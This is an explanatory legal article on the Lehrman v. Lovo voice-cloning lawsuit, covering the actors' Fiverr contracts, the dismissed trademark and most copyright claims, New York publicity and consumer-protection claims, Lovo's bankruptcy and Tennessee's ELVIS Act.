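# Lehrman v. Lovo and the law of AI voice cloning

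## The recordings, the lawsuit and the contract claims

In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two New York voice actors, Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage, accuse the California software company Lovo of copying their voices by computer from recordings it had bought for limited purposes, and of selling the copies to its subscribers. In his July *Opinion and Order* (2025), J. Paul Oetken, a federal judge in New York, dismissed most of their federal trademark and copyright claims but let them go ahead with their contract claims, their main claims under New York statutes and one copyright claim by Sage.

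A voice clone is a computer model that speaks any text in the voice of a particular real person. Lovo offers clones and other artificial voices through a subscription service called Genny. A customer uploads a script, picks a voice and gets back a narration. Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders, said on a podcast that a person had to read only 50 sentences before customers could make the voice say things that person had never said. The attraction is price, since a subscriber pays a monthly fee and owes the actor nothing for studio time or repeat use. Lehrman and Sage's *Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) puts the going rates for actors at $150 for a short local television recording, $2,000 for a one-time sales presentation and at least $6,000 for a commercial that runs for 13 weeks.

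Many American states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, likeness and, in many states, voice. New York's version is in Sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law, and the actors' claim under those sections is one of the claims that survived.

Nearly all the facts that follow are allegations. The July 2025 ruling decided Lovo's motion to dismiss, a request to end claims before anyone hears evidence. On such a motion, the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible legal claim. The ruling therefore determined which claims the actors could pursue, but did not decide whether their allegations were true.

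### Two jobs on Fiverr

Lovo found both actors on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, and in neither case did the buyer give the company's name. On October 29, 2019 a user called "tomlsg", whom the actors identify as Lee, offered Sage a job recording test scripts for radio ads. She asked what the recordings were for. He answered that nobody outside would hear them and that they "will only be consumed internally, so will not require rights of any sort." Sage pressed the point: if he later used the recordings in a broadcast, she hoped he would come back and order the right license. He repeated his first answer almost word for word. She delivered the audio and Lovo paid her $400. (The BBC, in *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward*, gave the figure as $800; the complaint and the ruling both have $400.)

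In May 2020, a buyer with the username "User25199087" hired Lehrman. Lovo's lawyers later identified the buyer as a Lovo employee. When Lehrman asked how the client would use his voice, the buyer wrote, "We are researching speech synthesis with different accents and voices," and promised that the voiceover would serve "academic research purposes only." Lehrman asked for a guarantee, and the buyer gave one and apologized for keeping the project's goal confidential. Lehrman then asked whether his voice would be repurposed, and the buyer replied that the script and the finished file were for research only. On May 18 Lehrman delivered 104 recordings, and Lovo paid him $1,200 for them.

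The buyer's mention of speech synthesis, the making of artificial speech, probably helps Lovo more than anything else in these exchanges, because it gave Lehrman some hint of what the company was doing. Lehrman and Sage answer that neither of them knew the term in 2020. Lehrman took academic research to mean studying qualities such as pitch and timbre, the kind of work that helps people with hearing loss.

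### The podcast and Lovo's reply

On July 11, 2023, the two were driving and listening to *Deadline Strike Talk*, a podcast covering the Hollywood strikes. The episode was about the dangers of AI, and its guest was a chatbot with Lehrman's voice. "We needed to pull the car over," he told the BBC. Simon Johnson, a professor at MIT, had typed the host's questions into ChatGPT and used Lovo's software to read the answers aloud. MIT's lawyers later confirmed that his team had used a paid Lovo subscription.

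The actors searched Lovo's catalog and found their voices in it. Lehrman's was called "Kyle Snow", which they say was the software's default voice from 2021 to September 2023 and which Lovo ranked fourth among its best voices. Sage's was called "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also used her voice in its fundraising. At a demonstration day for investors in Berkeley in spring 2020, it played a clip of her real recording alongside the clone reading the same words.

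Their lawyer sent Lovo a demand to stop on August 18, 2023. Twelve days later, Lovo's counsel confirmed that the company had made both "fictitious characters" from recordings it bought on Fiverr. But counsel argued that the use was "fully permissioned" because the freelancers had read Lovo's script in their own voices and handed over the files themselves. The freelancers did give permission for the recording sessions, but the parties dispute whether that permission covered everything Lovo did afterwards.

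Counsel added that the two voices were unpopular, that sales were negligible and that Lovo had removed them. Lehrman and Sage dispute all three statements. They say that Kyle Snow was still available in late November 2023, and that Sally Coleman was still available to outside software developers as late as August 2024. Lovo had told customers in its newsletter that it was retiring the two voices and eleven others because their licenses were expiring, but the actors say no license ever existed.

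### The suit and its two classes

Lehrman and Sage sued on May 16, 2024, and amended their complaint on September 25, adding copyright claims. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, in *Lehrman v. Lovo first amended complaint adds copyright claim* (2024), guessed that the actors had been waiting for the Copyright Office to register their recordings. The timing is consistent with that, since the office decided on the last of the registrations in late August. The amended complaint made sixteen claims, which Lovo's lawyers called a "kitchen sink approach", and asked for more than $5 million. Lovo moved to dismiss the entire complaint that November.

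The case is a proposed class action, meaning that the named plaintiffs ask to represent a larger group with the same grievance. A judge has to approve, or certify, the group first. The actors proposed two:

- A voice actor class takes in everyone whose voice Lovo used without permission or proper pay to build its software, or whose cloned voice it sold, or whose name it used in marketing. Lehrman and Sage estimate many hundreds of members, though they accept that Lovo may have had permission for some of its voices.
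- A consumer class takes in the customers who bought the software and used those voices. The theory here is that Lovo sold its subscribers commercial rights it did not own, and so left them open to lawsuits from the actors.

Oetken dismissed the three claims that depended on the consumer class's representative, a "John Doe", because the actors conceded during the briefing that he did not exist. The voice actor class stayed in the case alongside the actors' own surviving claims because Lovo had not separately asked the judge to strike it.

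### Four acts

"Cloning a voice" covers several different acts, and a law that reaches one of them may miss the next. Four matter here.

- Playing the original recording. Lovo played part of the audio that Sage had delivered to investors, and posted the presentation on YouTube. The listener hears Sage herself.
- Training the model. Lovo used the actors' recordings to teach its software. In a later brief, Pollock Cohen's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025), the actors' lawyers describe Lovo turning the recordings into spectrograms, which are pictures of how the energy at each frequency changes over time, and building a separate neural network for each voice. The public hears nothing at this stage.
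- Selling access to the clones. Lovo offered Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman to subscribers, with a promise of full commercial rights.
- Using the clones. A customer types a text and publishes the result, as Johnson's team did for the podcast. The customer picks the words, and Lovo may never learn what they were.

### How chat messages became a contract

Oetken took the contract claims first because some of the other claims depended on them. A buyer offered to pay for recordings, and the actors agreed on condition that he use them only in certain ways. He accepted the condition, they delivered the recordings and he paid, which is enough to form a contract in New York.

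Lovo's main objection rested on the Statute of Frauds. In New York, this rule voids certain contracts, including those that cannot be fully performed within a year, unless the party resisting them signed something in writing. The actors argued that their contracts were about delivering audio, which took days. Oetken rejected this argument because the promises Lovo had allegedly broken were limits on use with no end date, so the actors needed something in writing signed by Lovo.

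The judge found that the Fiverr chats could plausibly be the signed writing required by New York's statute of frauds, which allows electronic messages to serve as the writing. Lovo argued that the chats left out important terms, but they covered what the recordings were, what they cost and what the buyer could do with them, which was nearly all of the deal. Lovo also argued that the chats did not identify the parties. The judge answered that an agent may sign for a company and that "any symbol" counts as a signature if the person using it means to be bound, so a screen name can be enough. The same statute requires actual names for sales at public auction, which suggests that the legislature did not mean to require them for other contracts.

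Judge Oetken relied on a state appeals decision that an emailed settlement can bind a party who never typed a signature, but he acknowledged that no New York appeals court seemed to have applied that reasoning to the Statute of Frauds. As an alternative ground, he reasoned that several connected documents can together make up the required writing, and both sides had accepted Fiverr's terms of service to use the site. Lovo could not easily disown those terms because, as Oetken observed, it would "essentially have stolen Plaintiffs' recordings outright" if neither the terms nor the chats were binding.

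He left open the factual question of whether the documents are ultimately good enough. The state of the evidence may also matter, because Lehrman and Sage allege that Lovo deleted some of its Fiverr messages to Sage.

### What a Fiverr buyer gets

Lovo also relied on Fiverr's terms in its defense. Their general clause gives a paying buyer all intellectual property rights in the work, including copyright. If that clause had governed, Lovo would have owned the recordings and the actors would have had little basis for a copyright claim.

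But the next paragraph of the terms deals specifically with voice-over jobs. It gives the buyer only "basic rights", which let the buyer use the work forever and for any purpose except commercials and radio, television or internet spots. Promoting a product requires "Commercial Rights", which cost extra, and running the recording in broadcast or online commercials requires buying "Full Broadcast Rights". Lovo conceded that it had bought neither. Oetken thought it at least plausible that the voice-over paragraph displaced the general one, so that Lovo had only a limited license and the actors kept their copyrights.

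On that reading, the terms alone prohibit the investor presentation, because it promoted Lovo's product. They restrict training much less. They allow "any purpose except" commercials, and Lovo argued that this covered training its model. The chats were an obstacle to that argument, because in them the parties had plausibly agreed that Lovo would use Lehrman's recordings only for academic research and Sage's only for test scripts. Lovo had promised Sage that the use would be internal, and it might describe training that way, but the judge thought it self-evident that making test scripts for radio ads does not include building a commercial AI model. How the chats and the terms fit together will depend partly on which came first, which the complaint does not establish.

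Much therefore depended on a few questions that two freelancers happened to ask before uploading their files. An actor who took the same job on the same site without asking anything would have had only the standard terms to rely on, and a much weaker argument about training.

### Why the fraud claims failed

The actors say they were lied to, but Oetken rejected their fraud claim because they had not shown a loss that New York law compensates. The state's courts limit fraud damages to what the victim actually lost through the lie, and exclude what the victim might have earned without it. Lehrman and Sage had received the agreed fees and did not try to show that the recordings were worth more than Lovo paid. Lost future work and damage to reputation do not count under this rule.

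His other reason was that the alleged lie was a promise. In New York, a party who makes a contractual promise without meaning to keep it has breached a contract, while fraud usually requires a false statement about a present fact outside the bargain. The more clearly the actors could show that Lovo's assurances were contract terms, the harder it was to call them fraud. The actors also alleged in their complaint that Lovo hid its identity as an AI voice company when it placed the orders, which is a present fact. But they based the fraud claim on how Lovo would use the recordings, and the judge did not give them leave to amend it.

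### Whom a contract binds

The remaining claim, breach of contract, is a decent remedy against Lovo for the two plaintiffs. It could cover the investor presentation, the training and the sale of the clones, since all three allegedly went beyond what the buyer had promised. It doesn't apply to Lovo's customers, because neither Johnson's team nor any other subscriber who used the Kyle Snow voice to read a script had promised Lehrman anything.

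The contract claim doesn't help most other people whose voices are cloned. Lehrman and Sage brought it only for themselves, not for the proposed class, which makes sense because each claim depends on what one buyer wrote to one actor. They also allege that Lovo may have scraped some of its voices from the internet. Someone whose voice was cloned from a podcast or an online video has no promise to enforce. That person needs a right that holds against strangers, and the obvious places to look for one are trademark law, copyright and the right of publicity.

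## Why most trademark and copyright claims failed

Oetken dismissed all the trademark claims. Of the four copyright claims, he let one proceed and rejected two. He dismissed the fourth, which concerned the training of Lovo's model, but let the actors amend it. He had not ruled on the amended claim when Lovo filed for bankruptcy in May 2026.

### A voice as a trademark

Lehrman and Sage sued for false association and false advertising under Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. False association occurs when a seller misleads buyers about who made or approved a product.

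To show false association, the actors needed a distinctive mark and a likelihood that consumers would be confused. A mark identifies where a product comes from and is usually a name or logo, but courts have long let celebrities claim their image or persona as a mark. Lovo argued that a voice alone could never qualify and that the two actors were not celebrities. Oetken rejected both arguments. The Lanham Act covers any "name, symbol, or device", and another federal appeals court had already applied it to a sports broadcaster's recorded voice. A plaintiff also does not have to be famous. Consumers would not take a completely unknown voice for an endorsement, but the actors had alleged that their voices were well known and sought after, which was enough at this stage.

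The claim failed on whether the actors used their voices as marks at all, a point Lovo had hardly developed. A mark identifies the source of a product and is normally separate from the product. Celebrities blur that line because they sell their own identities. An advertiser who hires a Woody Allen lookalike uses Allen's identity to suggest that he approves of the product. A voice actor's clients mostly buy the sound itself, a script read with a certain tone, timbre and delivery, to use in their own productions. One of the actors' own supporters had written that unauthorized use "waters down the actor's product", and the judge italicized "product".

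He compared the voices to product designs, which courts protect only when buyers have come to associate the design with its maker, an association called secondary meaning. He borrowed an example from the Supreme Court, a cocktail shaker shaped like a penguin, which appeals to people as a shaker but does not identify its maker. Lawyers prove secondary meaning with evidence such as advertising budgets, consumer studies and press coverage, but Lehrman and Sage had not pleaded that their voices had acquired it.

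The trademark claim would probably have failed even if the voice actors had been more famous. In 1990 the federal appeals court for New York ruled against Babe Ruth's daughters, who had sued over a baseball calendar with three photographs of him. Everyone recognized Ruth, but the photographs indicated the calendar's contents, not its publisher. A New Jersey court had earlier refused Elvis Presley's estate a general trademark in his likeness. It accepted only the image of him singing into a microphone in a jumpsuit, which had become familiar through advertising. By the same logic, a voice actor could presumably protect a spoken tagline that advertised their services, but not the voice in which they read a client's script.

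### The newcomer who sounds alike

Oetken worried about where the actors' theory would lead. If Lehrman's voice were a mark, he could sue a new voice actor who happened to sound like him, because the Lanham Act requires neither intent to copy nor an exact match. Owners can also sell trademark rights. Jacques Cousteau assigned his to the Cousteau Society, which later used the Lanham Act to stop his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business.

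A newcomer who happens to sound like someone else is a good objection to any rule based on resemblance alone. But Lovo allegedly built Kyle Snow from Lehrman's recordings, and a legislature could easily separate the two cases by making liability depend on where the voice came from. Trademark law has no such test. Liability under it depends on whether buyers are likely to be confused, and an honest newcomer can confuse them as thoroughly as a clone. Oetken never reached the question of confusion, although the actors alleged that friends and colleagues had found the podcast voice virtually identical to Lehrman's.

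### Why the advertising was not false enough

A false advertising claim does not require a mark, but it does require a false or misleading statement about a product's "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" and a resulting injury. The actors pointed to the invented names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman, but Oetken found that Lovo had openly marketed the voices as clones of real actors.

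Lovo's promise that subscribers would get full commercial rights was a stronger basis for a false advertising claim, since it was untrue if the actors are right. Following earlier decisions, the judge held that a false claim about licensing does not concern a product's characteristics. He acknowledged a 2024 decision from his own court that supports the opposite view. In that case, a golf company had allegedly lied about holding licenses from the owners of branded courses, and that judge let the claim proceed because customers could take such licenses as endorsements. Although Lehrman and Sage lost on this point under federal law, they won on it under New York's consumer protection statutes, which have no comparable limit.

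The actors also weakened their case by alleging that customers chose Lovo because it was cheap and let them avoid asking an actor for consent. Customers with those motives got what they wanted, so the actors could not trace their lost work to a lie in Lovo's advertising.

### Four copyright claims

Copyright in a sound recording lets the owner stop others from duplicating, remixing or distributing the actual sounds fixed in it. But under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, it does not cover a new recording of other sounds, even if those sounds "imitate or simulate" the originals.

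Lovo first raised two procedural defenses. It argued that the actors had sued before registering their copyrights, which the Copyright Act forbids. Oetken pointed out that they had added the copyright claims only after registration. Lovo also argued that the three-year time limit had passed, because it had used Sage's recording in 2020. In New York's federal courts, that period starts when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it. The actors plausibly could not have known about it before they heard the podcast in 2023.

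**Sage's original recording.** This claim survived easily. Lovo had played part of Sage's audio to investors, and its lawyers seemed to concede this by giving the clip's length and word count. The license from Fiverr did not cover promotion. Lovo may still have a defense in fair use, the doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who writes about advertising law, has pointed out that comparative advertising may be fair use, and Lovo played the real voice beside the clone so that the audience could compare them. The analogy is imperfect because a company that compares its product with a rival's has usually not made its own product out of the rival's.

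**Training.** The actors alleged only that Lovo used their voices "to train Genny". They did not explain what training is, "even at a very high level of generality", so the judge could not tell which of their rights Lovo had allegedly infringed. He dismissed the claim but thought it might be easy to repair, and told the actors they could rely on public information about how such systems work. Lovo had raised fair use in only one sentence, so he left that defense open. He cited *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a California judge had held 17 days earlier that training a language model on books was fair use.

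Section 114(b) defeated the copyright claim over the clones' output. When Kyle Snow, Lehrman's clone, reads a new script, the audio contains none of the sounds Lehrman recorded, however closely it resembles his voice. Oetken saw no legal difference between the software and a human impersonator or a cover band, and he held that a voice as such is too abstract for copyright to protect. He set aside the possibility that a clone might perfectly recreate an entire recording, including both its words and its sound. The investor presentation came closest, because the clone read the same words as Sage, but the actors did not contend that Lovo's software had ever produced a perfect copy.

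**Contributory infringement.** The actors also tried to hold Lovo responsible for what its subscribers did with the clones. Contributory infringement requires that someone else infringe, and the actors pleaded no facts showing that any subscriber had reproduced the original recordings.

These rulings leave a voice actor with little federal protection once a clone is on sale. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) reached the same conclusion and stressed the importance of state law and "creative claims". Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) also contrasted the surviving contract and publicity claims with the dismissal of the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. The actors' lawyers, Pollock Cohen (2025), called the decision a victory, and their press release listed the contract and New York claims ahead of the "one federal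 copyright claim" that had survived. That order is a fair guide to the claims' relative value. The training claim was harder to assess. *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami, 2025) described the treatment of training on other people's content as still evolving.

### The training claim, second attempt

The training claim matters because it is the only way copyright might apply to a clone whose output is lawful. A human impersonator can listen to a recording and imitate it without copying it, but a computer may have to copy the recording to learn from it.

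The actors filed a second amended complaint on July 31, 2025, this time with an account of the process. They allege that Lovo first trained a general model on a large set of recordings that included theirs, so that it could recognize patterns in human speech. It turned the audio into spectrograms, the pictures of sound described earlier, and used a neural network to learn how text corresponds to vocal characteristics. It then trained the individual clones by one of two methods:

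- In a generative adversarial network, one model produces speech and a second guesses whether a sample is human or artificial. The first model improves by learning what fools the second.
- In likelihood training, the model adjusts itself until the exact sequences in the actor's recordings become as probable as possible.

The actors say that either method involves copying the recordings hundreds of thousands or even millions of times. They also say that Lovo went back to the original files whenever it updated the model or the two voices.

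Lovo asked the judge on September 15 to dismiss the new version too. Its lawyers called the account speculation in their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). They argued that the actors could not say which of the two methods Lovo had used, and that the two blog posts the actors relied on did not describe the alleged copying or reveal what Lovo itself did. Pollock Cohen replied on October 6 that only Lovo knows how it trained a closed system, that one source was Lovo's own blog, and that the judge had invited this kind of pleading. The reply seems strong at this stage because Oetken had asked for an explanation of training in general terms, and the actors supplied one.

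**Is a spectrogram a copy?** Lovo argued that copyright in a recording protects "actual sounds", that a spectrogram is a silent chart, and that all later training steps started from that chart. It added that a spectrogram captures only measurable attributes such as pitch and loudness, which the judge had already declined to protect. Pollock Cohen, the plaintiffs' law firm, compared the conversion to turning a CD into MP3s, which a New York court treated as copying in 2000. The firm argued that if Lovo converted the spectrograms back into audio, a listener would hear no difference. It also argued that Lovo's theory would let anyone escape copyright in a podcast by changing its file format.

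The wording of section 114(b) helps the actors because it covers copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds", and a picture from which a computer can rebuild a recording looks like an indirect recapture. Their factual claim is more doubtful, because the mel-spectrograms commonly used in speech software discard some of the information in the audio, and the software has to estimate what is missing when it turns them back into sound. A court would need evidence of how much a listener would notice, since that depends on the system.

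Lovo argued that the half-formed clones produced during training are imitations like the finished ones, and so just as lawful. The actors answered that they were suing over copies made during training, not over what subscribers generate, and that the July ruling on output covered only "the voice clones themselves". The actors are probably right about this. Oetken rejected the output claim and allowed a new training claim in the same opinion, which would make little sense if he thought the two were the same.

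Copying on a very small scale does not infringe copyright. Lovo argued that its copying was trivial because its software worked with phonemes, the smallest units of sound in a language, which Lovo compared to single frames of a video. Pollock Cohen responded that Lovo had used every recording the actors delivered, in full and repeatedly. If that is true, the size of the pieces the software later divided them into should not matter much.

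### Fair use

Even if Lovo copied the recordings, it can escape liability by showing fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

Lovo argued that its use of the recordings was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose. It relied on *Bartz* and on *Kadrey v. Meta*, another California decision about books, which both treated the training of language models as highly transformative. Lehrman had made his recordings for academic research and Sage had made hers as test scripts, and Lovo argued that training a commercial voice generator was quite different. Lovo was using the assurances it had allegedly broken as proof that its use was new. Pollock Cohen called this "absurd" and said both sides had the same purpose, to make money from professional voice recordings.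 It cited a Delaware ruling against a company that had copied summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing research tool with AI. That comparison fits these facts better than the book cases do, because Lovo was selling a substitute for the people whose work it had copied.

The next two factors, the nature of the work and the amount copied, probably matter less. Lovo argued that reading its own scripts aloud involved little creativity, though it admitted that the recordings were unpublished, which normally narrows fair use. It also argued that the amount copied should carry little weight because the public never hears the training copies. The actors stressed that Lovo had copied the recordings in full.

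The hardest question is the effect on the market. Lovo said the recordings had no market, since the actors had made them for one buyer using that buyer's scripts. Pollock Cohen defined the market as voice recordings by these two actors, and argued that Lovo had undercut it by selling synthetic versions of their voices at a steep discount.

The actors' copyright covers their recordings and not their future work, and section 114(b) lets other people compete with them by imitation. A court could therefore find that the clones had cost Lehrman jobs and still hold that this loss does not count under copyright law. The judges in the two California cases disagreed on a similar point. In *Bartz*, the judge compared authors' fear of competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many writers. In *Kadrey*, the judge thought that an endless stream of competing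 works could be a serious harm, although he ruled for Meta on the evidence before him. Lehrman and Sage's account of harm is more direct than that of either group of authors, since Lovo trained each clone to replace one identifiable person.

Both California judges ruled on fair use at summary judgment, after the parties had gathered evidence. The actors argued that Oetken should also wait, as at least one other court has. Thompson Coburn's *Courts are not short circuiting AI copyright claims at the pleading stage* describes a suit by authors against Bloomberg, alleging that it trained a language model on their books. That court refused to decide fair use on a motion to dismiss and let the claim go ahead.

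### Bankruptcy and the stay

Lovo filed a reply brief. The two sides twice got more time to exchange evidence, the second time until May 5, 2026. Oetken was due to hear the motion on the training claim on June 16.

Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on May 27, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). In Chapter 7, a trustee sells the debtor's assets to pay its creditors, and the filing automatically halts lawsuits against the debtor. Oetken stayed the case the next day and postponed all hearings and deadlines until further order, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026).

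Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities estimate evidently includes almost nothing for the actors' lawsuit, which seeks more than $5 million. Given Lovo's assets, even a complete victory would probably recover only a small part of that sum from the company itself.

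ChatGPT Is Eating the World's running record of the case shows no ruling on the training claim before the stay, and no certified class, settlement or trial date. The site's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) still listed the case on August 29, 2026, with settlements marked for several other suits but not this one.

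## State law on voices: New York, Tennessee and later lawsuits

On the first page of the ruling, Oetken wrote that Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law are better suited to a claim over a stolen voice than trademark or copyright law. Unlike a contract, these sections also protect actors whom Lovo never hired.

Section 50 forbids anyone to use a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and Section 51 lets that person sue. The use must also take place in New York. Lovo argued that the statute did not cover clones, that the actors had not alleged enough facts and that they had sued too late. The judge rejected all three arguments for the purposes of a motion to dismiss.

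### Does "voice" include a clone?

Lovo based its main argument on a 2021 amendment in which the legislature added Section 50-f, which covers a "digital replica" of a dead person. Lovo argued that because the legislature mentioned replicas only for the dead, it must have meant to exclude the living.

Oetken answered with the history of the amendment. In 2018, New York's highest court had decided the actress Lindsay Lohan's suit over a video game character. It held that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait" under Sections 50 and 51, although Lohan lost because the character did not look enough like her. So by 2021 the law already protected living people against digital replicas, but not the dead. The legislature filled that gap, and Oetken found no sign that it wanted to undo the Lohan decision.

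That decision concerned pictures, so the judge still had to decide whether its reasoning applied to voices. New York courts have long read "portrait or picture" to include any recognizable likeness, even a cartoon, because the statute protects a person's identity. He saw no principled reason to read "voice" more narrowly. If anything, he thought it was broader, since the word does not refer to any particular medium. He also worried that a narrower reading would let a company clone a voice from a short snippet of speech and make the clone say anything, forever.

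The reasoning is persuasive, but it is a federal judge's prediction of how New York's own courts would rule. Those courts tend to read Sections 50 and 51 narrowly, and the precedents he used on this point were about images. The prediction matters a great deal because New York has no common-law right of publicity that plaintiffs could use instead. The judge dismissed the actors' claims for unjust enrichment and conversion (the civil version of theft) because the Civil Rights Law displaces them, and he thought it also displaced their unfair competition claim.

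### Invented names

Lovo also pointed out that it had sold the voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", not as Lehrman and Sage. New York courts have often dismissed Section 51 suits over characters with made-up names, even when people could work out who had inspired them. But those plaintiffs complained that a fictional character shared some of their traits, whereas Lovo had allegedly copied two entire voices, and the legislature specifically chose to protect "voice". Letting a new name defeat the claim would open a "massive, judicially created loophole".

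The actors had little trouble alleging that people could recognize them. They attached statements from colleagues in the industry, and Lovo had advertised its clones as "practically indistinguishable" from the real voice. That marketing counted against Lovo here, although its openness about selling clones had helped it against the federal false advertising claim.

### The one-year limit

The copyright claims were filed in time because the actors could not have known about the clones before 2023. Section 51 is stricter because it gives a plaintiff one year from first publication, whether or not they knew about it. Lehrman and Sage sued on May 16, 2024, and Lovo had published a lot of material with their voices more than a year earlier.

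A republication restarts the limitations period if it is a separate publication on a new occasion, not just continued circulation of the old one. Most Section 51 cases involve something fixed, such as a photograph on a website, but a voice clone keeps producing new speech. The actors estimated that Lehrman's voice might have been used in hundreds of thousands of projects, and alleged that subscribers could still use it in September 2023. Oetken wrote, "If the republication exception is applicable anywhere, it is here," but he put off a final answer until there was evidence.

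Lovo could still argue that its subscribers made most of those new recordings, so any new publication was theirs. Lehrman could then rely on two promotional articles that Lovo published within the one-year limit, one about the Kyle Snow voice on June 21, 2023 and another featuring it on July 10. Sage needs the broader theory more, because her best example of advertising is the investor presentation from spring 2020, and leaving old material online does not normally count as republishing it.

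### Advertising the clone and selling it

The statute does not define advertising or trade. New York courts treat advertising as soliciting customers for a product or service, and trade as a use that draws business to the firm. The judge accepted that Lovo's investor presentation, promotional articles and tutorials met this test. The tutorials made the software more attractive by showing customers how to use it. He also found that Lovo's online marketing and its many customers in New York were enough of a link to the state. The statute does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest, but Lovo did not raise that defense.

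All of those examples are ways of promoting Genny. The actors mainly object that Lovo sold their voices, and Rebecca Tushnet, in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, doubts that the sale itself is a use for trade. She finds the opinion "a little wobbly" on this point and reads the New York cases to mean that the underlying product cannot be such a use. She also raises a defense that could hurt the actors' case more, which is that a company may generally advertise a lawful product by showing what is in it. If selling the Kyle Snow voice is lawful, then playing it in an advertisement may be lawful too.

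The wording of Section 51 partly supports her view. One clause lets a company sell material containing a person's voice to someone who will use it in a way the statute allows. A photo agency can rely on that clause when it sells a portrait to a newspaper. The clause helps Lovo less, because Lovo told subscribers they could use the clones in advertising and promotion, which require written consent under the statute. A company that licensed clones only for news reports would have a better argument.

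If the actors won, Section 51 would allow a court to order Lovo to stop and to award damages for their injuries. A jury could add exemplary damages, which punish the defendant, if Lovo had used the voices knowingly. The section doesn't provide for legal fees, and it sets no minimum award, so an actor has to prove how much money they lost because of the clone. That could be hard if Tushnet is right to question how much of the actors' loss came from Lovo's advertising and how much from the product.

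### The promise of commercial rights

The actors also kept a claim under Sections 349 and 350 of New York's General Business Law, which prohibit deceptive business practices and false advertising. The claim covered what Lovo told its subscribers, but not what the buyers told the actors on Fiverr, because the actors were not acting as consumers in those chats.

Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights, including for advertising, audiobooks and promotion. But a subscriber who used the Kyle Snow voice in a commercial could be liable to Lehrman under Sections 50 and 51, so subscribers had paid for something worth less than Lovo had promised. This claim depends entirely on the publicity ruling because, as Oetken noted, Lovo's promise was accurate under federal copyright and trademark law.

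Lovo objected that the actors were not its customers and that nobody had misled them. But New York lets a competitor sue if it loses business because consumers were deceived, and the judge reasoned that Lovo could take the actors' clients only because it claimed to sell voices those clients could legally use. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with his analysis of the federal false advertising claim, where he attributed the lost work to Lovo's low prices and convenience.

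An earlier appeals decision had rejected a similar claim as a private dispute. In that case, businesses had used models' photographs without their consent. The judge found this case different because Lovo had resold the voices to the public and so exposed its customers to lawsuits.

Tushnet would hold subscribers liable only for their own advertising or trade uses, which would make Lovo's promise false for a commercial but perhaps true for a staff training video. She also suspects that federal copyright law displaces the whole claim. The judge accepted that copyright law would displace a claim about a false copyright license, and Tushnet is unsure how advertising "commercial rights" differs from advertising a proper license. The judge would presumably answer that the missing permission concerned the actors' voices, which copyright does not cover.

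A winning plaintiff can recover actual damages or a fixed sum ($50 under Section 349, $500 under Section 350), whichever is greater, and the court may also award attorney's fees.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee wrote its law with voice cloning in mind. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, took effect on July 1, 2024. It amended a 1984 statute that had protected names, photographs and likenesses but not voices. The statute now defines a voice as any sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation. This definition settles whether simulated voices are covered, a question Oetken spent several pages on under New York law.

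The Act makes three kinds of conduct unlawful without the person's permission:

- Knowingly using someone's voice to advertise, to raise funds or to solicit purchases.
- Publishing, performing or otherwise making a voice available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorize the use. There need be no advertising.
- Distributing or otherwise making available software, or any other tool, whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorization. This is toolmaker liability, meaning that whoever supplies the software is responsible as well as whoever uses it.

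The person can sue, and so can the heirs of someone who has died. A record company can also sue on behalf of an artist it has under an exclusive contract, which helps singers much more than freelance voice actors. Courts can order the defendant to stop, have infringing material seized or destroyed, and award actual damages plus the defendant's profits. The award of profits would matter to Lehrman and Sage, who might find it easier to count Lovo's subscription revenue than their own lost jobs.

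Playing Sage's recording to investors looks like using her voice to advertise. It may also count as using it for fundraising, though a court might take "fundraising" to mean charity appeals. The Act probably does not cover training, because Lovo had not yet made anything available to the public. A subscriber who published a clip would be liable only if they knew that Lehrman had not agreed. Simon Johnson's team at MIT had paid for a service that promised full rights, so it presumably did not know this.

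Lovo would have difficulty defending its sale of the clones. It made two recognizable voices available to the public, and after the actors' letter of August 2023 it could hardly claim not to know they objected. Lovo might argue that a model is not a "sound" until someone uses it to generate speech, but the samples in its catalog were already sounds.

Whether Lovo is also liable as a toolmaker depends on what counts as the tool. Genny as a whole turns text into speech using a large catalog of voices. If most of those voices are properly licensed or wholly artificial, its primary function is not to produce anyone's voice without permission. Kyle Snow's only function, however, is to produce Lehrman's voice. The actors say Lovo built a separate neural network for each clone, which helps their case because a court could treat each network as a separate piece of software. Treating each clone as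 its own tool seems better, because otherwise a company could escape liability for an unlawful clone by selling it together with a thousand lawful ones.

The two New Yorkers would have trouble using the Act. It gives rights to "every individual," not only Tennessee residents, but a court first has to decide which state's law governs, and courts in New York generally apply the publicity law of the plaintiff's home state. Most of Lovo's alleged conduct also came before the Act took effect in July 2024. The main exceptions are Sage's clone, which she says outside developers could still reach that August, and the comparison of her real and cloned voices, which the actors say was still on Lovo's website when they amended their complaint in September.

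### The free speech objection

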